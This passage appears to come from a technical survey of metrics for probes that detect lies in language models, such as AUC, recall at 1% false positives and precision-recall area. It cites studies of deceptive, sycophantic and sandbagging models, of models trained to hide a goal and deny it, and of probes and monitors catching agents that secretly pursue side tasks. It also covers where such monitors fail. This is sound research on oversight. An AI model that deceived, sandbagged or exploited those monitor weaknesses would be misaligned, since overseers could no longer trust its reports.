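$$\text{pAUC}(f_0) = \int_0^{f_0} \text{TPR}(f)\, df$$

Dividing partial AUC by $f_0$, the highest false positive rate allowed, gives the average recall over false positive rates from 0 to $f_0$. Because partial AUC uses several thresholds, it is a little less sensitive to the exact limit than recall at a single threshold. A useless probe has an average recall of $f_0/2$, or 0.5% when $f_0$ is 1%. Some software rescales partial AUC so that a useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, so readers need to know which version a paper reports.

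Models with nearly identical AUCs can have very different recall at low false positive rates. In *SPARC* (2026), a study of recognizing authorship from speech transcripts, GPT-5-mini had an AUC of 0.790 and Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.789. At a 1% false positive rate, GPT-5-mini accepted 27.7% of the positive cases and Llama accepted 13.3%. At 0.1%, they accepted 12.1% and 1.1%. These were prompted language models rather than probes, and part of the gap may come from how they assigned scores. A model that mostly answers with a few round numbers produces many ties, and if 3% of the negative cases share the top score, no threshold can flag exactly 1% of them.

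### Deception probes ranked by both measures

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report accuracy and AUC for five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built the training pairs from 306 facts, removing the last five words of each and adding a system prompt before it that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on the Apollo study's roleplaying data, which has 371 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive reply.

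| Probe | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Lies caught, of 371 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.706 | 7.8% | 29 |
| Difference in means, last token | 0.669 | 1.1% | 4 |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.657 | 4.9% | 18 |
| Difference in means, average over tokens | 0.654 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 | 1.1% | 4 |

(The counts in the last column follow from the published rates.)

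The difference-in-means probe on the last token comes second by AUC but ties for last by recall. The probe with learned token weights has a slightly lower AUC but catches more than four times as many lies. The published AUC and recall figures therefore rank these two probes in opposite orders, but the disagreement is fragile. The 95% intervals for the two AUCs are 0.63 to 0.71 and 0.62 to 0.69, so the AUC order could easily be chance, and the recall figures depend on the three or four highest-scoring honest replies. It is much clearer that none of these probes would be useful as a monitor with a 1% limit, including the one whose AUC is well above chance.

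Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy and tested them on replies to a professor who gets some arithmetic wrong. The difference-in-means probe on the last token had an AUC of 0.879 and a recall of 20% at 1% false positives. The probe with learned token weights had an AUC of 0.861 but a recall of only 5%. The normal model would have predicted recalls of 25% and 21%, which is roughly right for the first probe but far too high for the second.

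AUC can also understate a probe's advantage. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a knowing falsehood. They then tested how well the probes caught agents secretly pursuing a side task, compared with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions. On two benchmarks, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, only slightly above the best text monitors' 0.977 and 0.976. But when the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe at a 1% false positive rate caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the test data itself, so all the recall figures may be slightly optimistic.

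A change in training can also affect AUC and recall at a low false positive rate differently. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared balanced training sets with sets that contained many more negative examples. On MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, with 50 to 150 dishonest examples, adding honest examples raised AUC by 0.007 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.041. When they trained probes on one to ten spam emails and tested them on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. These are averages over the five best probes, and they call the text-message results inconclusive. They argue that recall at a low false positive rate can matter more than AUC when monitoring is costly.

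### How few statements determine the 1% point

As with thresholds set on ordinary chat, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 true statements depends on only ten of them, so the false positive rate on new data could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. For a probe with an AUC of 0.92 in the normal model, recall would then be between 25% and 44%.

With fewer than 100 true statements, even one false alarm pushes the false alarm rate above 1%, so Bajwa and Poesio leave recall at that rate blank. One of their deception test sets, AI Liar, has only 27 honest replies. Four of their five probes had AUCs above 0.95 on it, but 27 honest replies are too few to show how those probes would do at a 1% limit on false alarms.

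Labelling errors also matter more here. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their data set are wrong. Suppose the same share of the "honest" replies in a test set were really lies, and a probe correctly gave them very high scores. They would use up about three-quarters of the false alarms that a 1% limit allows, but would lower AUC by less than 0.01.

A paper should also state which replies the 1% refers to. Bajwa and Poesio measured it on the honest replies in the test set. For the Apollo probe, it referred to unrelated chat, and Cooney and colleagues had to correct the threshold. Recall at 1% of the test set's honest replies depends only on how the probe ranks the test replies, as AUC does, whereas recall at 1% of unrelated chat depends on a threshold carried over from that chat.

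### When AUC falls below 0.5

An AUC near 0 means the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but scores true statements higher than false ones. Reversing the sign of every score would turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. So a probe with an AUC of 0.1 is far more informative than one with 0.5, even though its unreversed scores do worse than random guessing.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports such a reversal for a probe trained on its "expectation-inverted" data set, which combines Azaria and Mitchell's statements with a prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so the *true* statements count as lies. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUC above 0.95 on held-out data of the same kind, but only about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. The probe had probably learned, in part, to score true statements as lies. If it had learned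 nothing else, its AUC on the ordinary types would have been close to 0.

The reversal was not symmetric, since probes trained on the ordinary types of truth had an AUC of about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data, close to chance. The study explains such patterns with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which compares the directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two probes but gives little weight to differences along which the test activations hardly vary. This similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When $w_A$ was trained on one domain and $w_B$ on the test domain, it predicted the AUC of the transferred probe $w_A$ with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. If the two probes' scores are negatively correlated, the transferred probe tends to have an AUC below 0.5. Because the similarity depends on the test activations, transfer from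 A to B can differ from transfer from B to A.

An informal study posted on a forum in 2026 found stronger reversals. Its author trained probes on honest and deceptive roleplaying replies and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The AUCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273 in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes may have picked up style instead of deception, because the small models were given replies written by a 70-billion-parameter model, and one data set was free dialogue while the other was multiple choice. The mean AUC across all 30 transfers between three data sets was 0.468, which is close to chance and would not reveal these five strong reversals on its own.

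Reversing the scores would have raised the five sandbagging AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but finding out that they need reversing takes some labels from the new data. A few are enough. If the scores for true and false statements are each normally distributed and the probe's AUC is 0.28, comparing the mean scores of ten false and ten true statements would give the correct direction about 97% of the time. Setting a threshold for 1% false positives, by comparison, takes at least hundreds of true statements. Without any labels, a user can't tell whether to reverse the scores, and the direction that is right for sandbagging may be wrong for another kind of lie.

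### Why negated statements reversed the ranking

The best-known reversals involve negation. SAPLMA's training data contained only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger language model and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most versions of the probe classified fewer than half of these statements correctly. They concluded that the probe had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

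Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They model the activation of a statement about topic $i$ as

$$\mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

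The reversal follows from a little algebra. For affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false averages is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements alone learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. Along the learned direction, the true and false averages of negated statements are therefore separated by

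$$2(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, true negated statements score lower on average than false ones, and the AUC on negated statements falls below 0.5. If the two are equally long, the averages are equal and the AUC is about 0.5. More affirmative data would not help, because one can't tell from affirmative statements how much of the learned direction comes from $t_P$.

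Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements about several topics. On topics left out of training, $t_P$ alone had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, while $t_G$ had an AUC close to 1 for both. An ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement did about as well as $t_G$, so the improvement comes mostly from the training data.

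A test set that mixes affirmative and negated statements could have hidden all of this. A probe that relied only on $t_P$ would give high scores to false affirmative statements and true negated ones, and low scores to the others. With equal numbers of all four types, the pooled AUC would be 0.5, even though the probe would rank the negated statements almost perfectly and the affirmative ones in almost exactly the reverse order.

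This does not fully answer Levinstein and Herrmann, who had also tried adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data and still found poor performance. Bürger and colleagues used a balanced mix across topics, a simpler probe and a newer language model, and it isn't clear which of these made the difference. They also tested only a limited range of statements. Their result leaves open Levinstein and Herrmann's broader worry that a probe might detect whether a statement is widely believed, which for simple facts is nearly the same as whether it is true.

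Affirmative and negated statements also needed slightly different thresholds. Bürger and colleagues therefore added a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of statement and fitted a logistic regression to the scores along both directions. On unseen topics this probe was 94% accurate, about the same as ordinary logistic regression. On 104 clear-cut lies and honest replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-playing scenarios, it was again 94% accurate, while ordinary logistic regression was 79% accurate. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the ordinary probe had a worse direction for these replies or only a worse threshold.

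### Accuracy and AUC under a full reversal

We again use the probe with a separation of 2.5 from the earlier worked example, on a balanced test set. "Reversed" means the true and false statements have swapped score distributions.

| Ranking and threshold | Accuracy | Best attainable accuracy | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, threshold midway | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 57% |
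| Correct, threshold 2 off centre | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 57% |
| No signal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Reversed, threshold 2 off centre | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0% |
| Reversed, threshold midway | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0% |

If the threshold is midway between the classes, a full reversal turns an accuracy of 0.89 into 0.11, which is obvious. As the threshold moves away from the midpoint, accuracy gets closer to 0.5, until it no longer distinguishes a reversed probe from a useless one. Best attainable accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, because no threshold on a reversed ranking does better than putting every statement in one class. Recall at 1% false positives is hardly better, because it is about 0% for a reversed probe and 1% for a useless one, and detecting that difference requires many false statements. Only AUC is far from its chance value for a reversed probe whether the threshold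 is well or badly placed.

### The case for AUC

Bajwa and Poesio choose AUC as their main measure because their logistic-regression scores are centred at zero and their difference-in-means scores are not, so no single threshold suits both. Accuracy at a shared threshold would partly reflect where the scores are centred. AUC measures whether a probe's scores give a useful ranking, and a researcher with some labelled data can then choose a threshold for each probe and reverse the sign of its scores if necessary.

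This defence works for a shifted threshold or a reversed sign, but not for poor recall at a low false positive rate, which comes from the ranking itself. If 2% of the honest replies score above nearly all the lies, moving the threshold or rescaling the scores won't help, and the probe needs a different direction or different inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues found this problem with a model they had trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. When the model gave the same denial to users of the free tier, the probe's AUC was 0.75, but at a 2% false positive rate its recall was also 2%, no better than flagging replies at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to those users, in which case the probe was right not to flag the denials.

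Even when a transferred probe has a low AUC, training on more varied data may recover the signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each, including the two kinds of lying on which transfer had failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more training data and larger probes on eight models. Seven were models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, on which the earlier probes had done poorly, and the eighth was the cloud-provider model. The new probes reached AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The lowest AUC, 0.63, was for a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behavior, which suggests that without the example the model may not have represented its own denial as false.

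## What happens to each metric when falsehoods are rare?

Many of the test sets described so far are about half false, but falsehoods would probably make up a much smaller share of the statements a monitor scores in ordinary use. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 statements, 50 of them false. Its AUC is 0.92 in the normal model and its threshold is midway between the two classes, so its recall is 0.84 and its false positive rate is 0.16. It catches 42 of the 50 false statements and wrongly flags 152 of the 950 true ones.

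The probe's accuracy is (42 + 798)/1,000, or 0.84, which is lower than the 0.95 achieved by calling every statement true. Precision, the share of flagged statements that are false, is 42/194, or about 22%, so a reviewer checking the flagged statements would read between three and four true ones for every false one.

Compared with a baseline that calls every statement true, a probe makes one fewer error for each false statement it catches (a hit) and one more for each true statement it flags as false (a false alarm). It is therefore more accurate than the baseline only if it has more hits than false alarms, which means a precision above one half.

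Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$ and on the ratio of the two rates that make up the ROC curve:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Here the ratio of the rates is 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. For the probe to beat the baseline at a base rate of 5%, the ratio would have to exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to exceed 99.

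This table shows the same probe at the midpoint threshold and at a stricter one, which has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 37%.

| Base rate | Accuracy of calling everything true | Accuracy, midpoint | Precision, midpoint | Accuracy, strict | Precision, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
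| 1% | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Accuracy at the midpoint stays at 0.84 only because the probe is equally accurate on both classes. At the strict threshold, the probe passes nearly all true statements, so accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.98 as falsehoods become rarer, even though the probe still misses 63% of them.

Choosing a better threshold doesn't help much either. At a base rate of 5%, the most accurate threshold for a probe with an AUC of 0.92 catches about 16 of the 50 false statements, with 6 false alarms. Its accuracy is 0.96, one percentage point above the baseline.

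### Why AUC and balanced accuracy stay the same

AUC and balanced accuracy don't change when falsehoods become rarer, because both are calculated from rates within each class. If every true statement appeared ten times in the test set, the number of pairs of a false and a true statement and the number of correctly ordered pairs would both grow tenfold, so AUC would stay the same. The false positive rate would also stay the same, since there would be ten times as many false alarms and ten times as many true statements. For the probe above, AUC is 0.92 and balanced accuracy is 0.84 at every base rate in the table. A probe that calls every statement true always has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is why *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* recommends the measure for unbalanced test sets.

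Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated the effect of class imbalance on AUC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. For three classifiers of different quality, they drew 10,000 cases at a time, with 1, 9 or 99 negative cases for every positive one, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC stayed the same at all three ratios.

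That simulation draws the new negative cases from the same distribution as the old ones, which may not hold for real data. Suppose 20% of the probe's 950 true statements are harder to classify, perhaps because they are surprising or clumsily worded, and their average score is one standard deviation higher. AUC then falls from 0.92 to 0.89, and balanced accuracy at the midpoint threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.81. If developers have trained away a model's obvious lies, the rare ones left may also be harder to detect than the lies in a test set.

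*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be in video models. Its linear probes, trained on models that answer questions about video, score whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer. They therefore measure readiness to answer, not truthfulness. A baseline that used only elapsed time had an AUC of 0.950 when the "not ready" examples all came from before the evidence appeared, but a similar baseline had an AUC of 0.527 when they came from both before and after it. With the same change, the AUC of the probe on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 0.919 to 0.874.

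### Accuracy can fall while recall, balanced accuracy and F1 rise

If 10 of 100 statements are false, lowering a probe's threshold might raise the number of false statements it catches from 3 to 8 and the number of true statements it wrongly flags from 2 to 10.

| Metric | 3 hits, 2 false alarms | 8 hits, 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.80 |
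| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can also be calculated from three counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a probe can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious falsehood.

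Lowering the threshold added 13 flags, of which 5 (38%) were correct. The metrics moved in different directions because the share of extra flags that must be correct for a metric to rise differs between them. For accuracy, the share must be more than half, and for precision it must be more than 60%, the share of the earlier flags that were correct, so both fell. F1 rises if the share is more than half of F1's previous value, which here means more than 20%. Balanced accuracy rises if the share is above the 10% base rate, and recall rises if any extra flag is correct, so these three metrics all rose.

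AUC is the same in both columns. Whether the second column is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed falsehood is than a false alarm, and the metrics weight these two errors differently.

The formula for F1 doesn't include true negatives. If we add 1,000 easy true statements and the probe labels them all correctly, accuracy in the second column rises from 0.88 to 0.99 and F1 stays at 0.57. But if the error rates stay fixed, F1 depends on the base rate, because false alarms increase in proportion to the number of true statements. The probe with recall 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.16 has an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced test set, 0.34 at a base rate of 5% and 0.10 at 1%. F1 scores from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

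### When the best threshold barely beats a constant answer

Ben-Ami and colleagues trained a probe on 3,059 stretches of video, or windows, of which 69% were "ready". They then applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, a benchmark on which only 13% of 3,913 windows were ready. Its AUC there was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But it called 99.3% of the windows ready, so its accuracy was only 0.138, whereas the trivial baseline of calling every window "not ready" would have scored about 0.87.

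Ben-Ami and colleagues then tried to repair the threshold with labels from eight videos of the new data, leaving the probe's direction alone. They give detailed results for four data sets:

| Data | Base rate | Old threshold | Youden, eight videos | New constant, eight videos | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
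| Fine-grained Action | 0.273 | 0.576 | 0.646 | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| NExT-GQA | 0.197 | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| ActivityNet | 0.185 | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

(All the figures after the base rate are accuracies. The "new constant" method refits the constant in a logistic curve and leaves the slope as it was.)

On the seven data sets with low base rates (0.13 to 0.29), AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76. The old threshold was on average 0.233 less accurate than the best one, and refitting it on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. OVO-Bench has about 93 scored windows per video, so eight of its videos provide roughly 740 windows. On five other data sets, all balanced, the gap was only 0.008, and refitting on eight videos made accuracy worse.

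The last two columns show that the best threshold beat the constant answer by at most 0.028, and on OVO-Bench it was 0.001 worse. A threshold above every score gives the constant answer, so a true optimum can't be worse, and the small deficit presumably comes from how the thresholds were selected or averaged. Most of the recovered accuracy therefore comes from saying "not ready" far more often, which requires no probe.

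The normal model predicts the same thing. At an AUC of 0.748 and a base rate of 0.131, the most accurate threshold flags only about 6% of the ready windows and beats the constant answer by a quarter of a percentage point. On a balanced test set, the same AUC allows an accuracy of 0.68, 18 points above the constant answer.

Youden's rule scores lower than the refitted constant on all four data sets, and lower than the old threshold on NExT-GQA. The rule maximizes balanced accuracy, but the table reports plain accuracy, so the lower scores don't mean the rule failed.

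A probe that can't beat a constant answer may still be useful. On ActivityNet, Ben-Ami and colleagues also used readiness scores to choose when to answer, taking the model's answer from the highest-scoring window seen by a deadline. Choosing that window only requires a good ranking. With a probe fitted to that data set, the model answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.0% when they chose the window by the model's own confidence and 35.8% when it answered at the end of the video.

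### Training a probe on a handful of lies

If lies are rare, a developer will also have few of them to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this problem with 1 to 10 positive examples. One of their two tasks was MASK, an honesty benchmark that uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They kept only the questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered correctly without pressure, so that the probes would learn to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

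On MASK, with 50 to 150 dishonest examples, keeping the surplus honest replies worked better on average than discarding them to balance the training set. Training with 340 honest replies raised AUC by 0.055 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.034, averaged over the five best probes. For spam emails, using 1,750 negative examples raised AUC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093. The linear probes weighted the classes equally in training, so the few positive examples counted as much in total as the many negative ones.

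Doubling the number of positive examples with spam generated by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated emails.

These experiments simulate rare lies in the training set but not in the test set, which was deliberately kept half positive and half negative. The results therefore show that a probe can learn a useful ranking from a few examples, but they don't show what fraction of its flags would be correct in use. That fraction can be low even for an excellent probe. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a probe that catches every lie at a 1% false positive rate has a precision of only 9%.

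### Is the area under the precision-recall curve better than AUC?

Since AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, some researchers prefer to plot precision against recall for every threshold and report the area under that curve. A common way to estimate it is to go down the ranking from the top, calculate the precision at each false statement, and average the results. Scores unrelated to the labels give an area equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set. For the probe with an AUC of 0.92, the normal model gives an area of about 0.92 when half the statements are false, 0.54 when 5% are, and 0.27 when 1% are.

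Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this measure in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier that catches 500 of 1,000 positive cases at a false positive rate of 0.16. With 1,000 negative cases, it produces 160 false alarms and has a precision of about 75%. With 10,000, it produces 1,600 false alarms and has a precision of about 25%. Its point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader might think it performs well in both.

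Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same AUC, 0.8, but different precision-recall areas, because one ranked far more positive cases at the top. They found a similar disagreement between the measures when they compared programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, using 111 positive cases and 13,444 negative ones. RNAmicro had the best AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and the best precision-recall area, 0.106.

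McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that the precision-recall area is better for rare classes. They write both measures as averages over the scores $s$ of the positive cases, which here are the false statements:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(s)\right], \qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(s)}{q(s)}\right]$$

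Here $q(s)$ is the share of all statements that score above $s$. It is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight. The base rate appears explicitly only as a fixed factor outside the average, but it also affects $q$.

The precision-recall area gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, whether or not falsehoods are rare. In the earlier ten-statement example, half the statements are false, and probe C ranks them FFTFT FTFTT, with an AUC of 0.76 and a precision-recall area of 0.81. Correcting any misordered pair of neighbours raises AUC by 0.04. Swapping the third and fourth statements raises the precision-recall area by 0.050, but swapping the seventh and eighth raises it by only 0.018.

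McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how the model will be used. They recommend AUC for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them, and when missing a positive case is the worse mistake. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are costly, as when a laboratory has money to test only the most promising drug candidates. A lie monitor whose reviewers have little time resembles the second case, so their argument doesn't rule out using the precision-recall area there, but it does imply that the rarity of lies isn't a sufficient reason to use it.

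They also warn about data that mixes groups with different base rates. In a simulation with 5% positive cases in one group and 1% in the other, selecting models by precision-recall area mostly improved the ranking within the first group, and in one version it made the second group's ranking worse. For probes, selecting this way would favour the topic with the highest rate of lies. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four standard fairness data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias became clearer as the base rates diverged. The theorem behind the warning also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated on the low-rate group, which is often untrue of transferred probes.

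McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of language models and found 424 that made the general claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

In reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier, Richardson and colleagues accept that AUC can miss a difference at the top of the ranking, but say the remedy is the partial AUC. In their simulation, the partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 10% distinguished the classifier with the better top ranks and did not change with the base rate. The precision-recall area also distinguished it, but by an amount that depended on the base rate. Subtracting the chance level or dividing by it did not remove this dependence, because the base rate affects each classifier differently. Precision-recall areas from test sets with different base rates therefore can't be compared, even after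 such a correction.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also defends AUC, stating that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". It says precision-recall areas are lower on unbalanced data because the two areas measure different things, not because AUC exaggerates. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare classes, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the older view that the precision-recall area is more informative. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) is more careful, accepting that AUC favours neither class but noting that a small change in the false positive rate can hide many false alarms. Across a million honest replies, a rise of one percentage point in that rate adds 10,000 false alarms.

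The critics have the better argument about comparing probes, and Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that someone deciding whether to use a probe needs to know its precision. But a precision-recall area measured on a half-false test set reflects precision only at that set's base rate. Readers can calculate precision at the real base rate using the formula at the start of this section, if they have the recall, the false positive rate and a guess at the real base rate. For a probe with 37% recall at a 1% false positive rate, precision is 97% on the balanced test set and 4% if one reply in 1,000 is a lie.

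## How does the make-up of the test set change each metric?

Two test sets with the same base rate can still give the same probe very different results. One reason is that "accuracy" has a different meaning when a test set consists of matched pairs, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". With data like these, a researcher can report any of three figures:

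- Pairwise accuracy: the share of pairs in which the false member outscores the true member of the same pair.
- AUC: the same share over all combinations of a false and a true statement, including those from different pairs.
- Accuracy on single statements: the usual accuracy, at one threshold.

Pairwise accuracy is a ranking measure, despite its name. It depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so it needs no threshold, and adding a constant to both scores does not change it. It can be much higher than AUC or ordinary accuracy. Suppose 100 pairs have scores that differ widely from one pair to the next, but within each pair the false statement scores 0.01 higher than the true one. Pairwise accuracy is then 1.00, while AUC and the best attainable accuracy are both 0.505.

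Real data are less extreme. Suppose false statements score 2 points higher on average, each statement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each pair has an offset that raises or lowers both its members equally. If the offsets are normal with standard deviation $\tau$, then

$$\text{pairwise} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \quad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2(1+\tau^2)}}\right), \quad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

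| Spread of the pair offsets, $\tau$ | Pairwise accuracy | AUC | Best accuracy on single statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Offsets cancel within a pair but not between pairs. Even without offsets, pairwise accuracy is higher than accuracy on single statements, because a false statement with a low score still wins if its partner scores lower. (Pairwise accuracy isn't always the highest figure. If each true statement scored 0.01 above its false partner in the 100 widely spread pairs, it would be 0 and AUC would be 0.495.)

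Some studies report more than one of these measures under the same name. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post, tested 1,440 probes on 18 data sets. On 16 of them, "accuracy" is how often the correct answer had a higher truth score than an incorrect answer to the same question. The other two don't group answers by question, so there it means accuracy at the best threshold on the ROC curve. The post reports that 36% of probes from the middle and later layers recovered over 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test domain. That ratio is hard to interpret alone, since random guessing would recover 80% wherever the best probe's accuracy was only 62.5%.

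### Contrast pairs and the sign of an unsupervised probe

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels, is an influential example of pairwise accuracy. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote two versions of each yes-no question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They subtracted the mean activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and did the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last.

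They then trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimizing the average of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, since the probe could otherwise give every version a probability of 0.5.

To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and chooses "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. This looks like a threshold, but it reduces to a comparison within the pair:

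$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right] > \tfrac{1}{2} \iff p^+ > p^-$$

The probe's constant cancels too, but subtracting the means still sets a threshold. In terms of the original activations, CCS answers "Yes" when the gap between the two versions' scores exceeds the average gap in the data set. Like Marks and Tegmark's mean threshold, this average works well only on balanced data, which Burns and colleagues used.

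CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five language models and ten data sets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. These figures can be compared fairly because all three methods choose between two answers to the same question. SAPLMA also averaged 71% on one model, but comparing it with CCS would be unfair because SAPLMA had to classify each statement alone.

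CCS finds its direction without labels, but the evaluation uses labels to decide which end of it means "true". Replacing each probability with 1 minus itself leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, and the second as well if the two probabilities add up to 1. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both interpretations on each test set and kept the more accurate one. They also describe a way to choose the interpretation without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it for their results.

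Keeping the better of two signs means accuracy can never fall below 0.5. A useless probe tested on $n$ questions has an expected accuracy of about $0.5 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.52 with the 400 test questions in most of their data sets. The effect can be much larger in transfer results, where a probe that reverses on a new data set and gets only 20% of the answers right would be reported as 80% accurate. Good transfer by this measure therefore can't rule out reversals like those that negated statements caused in SAPLMA.

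Matched pairs also don't guarantee that a probe has found knowledge. Pairing removes whatever the two versions share, and subtracting the means removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS implicitly assumes the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge, which may not be true.

### Pooled AUC and AUC within topics

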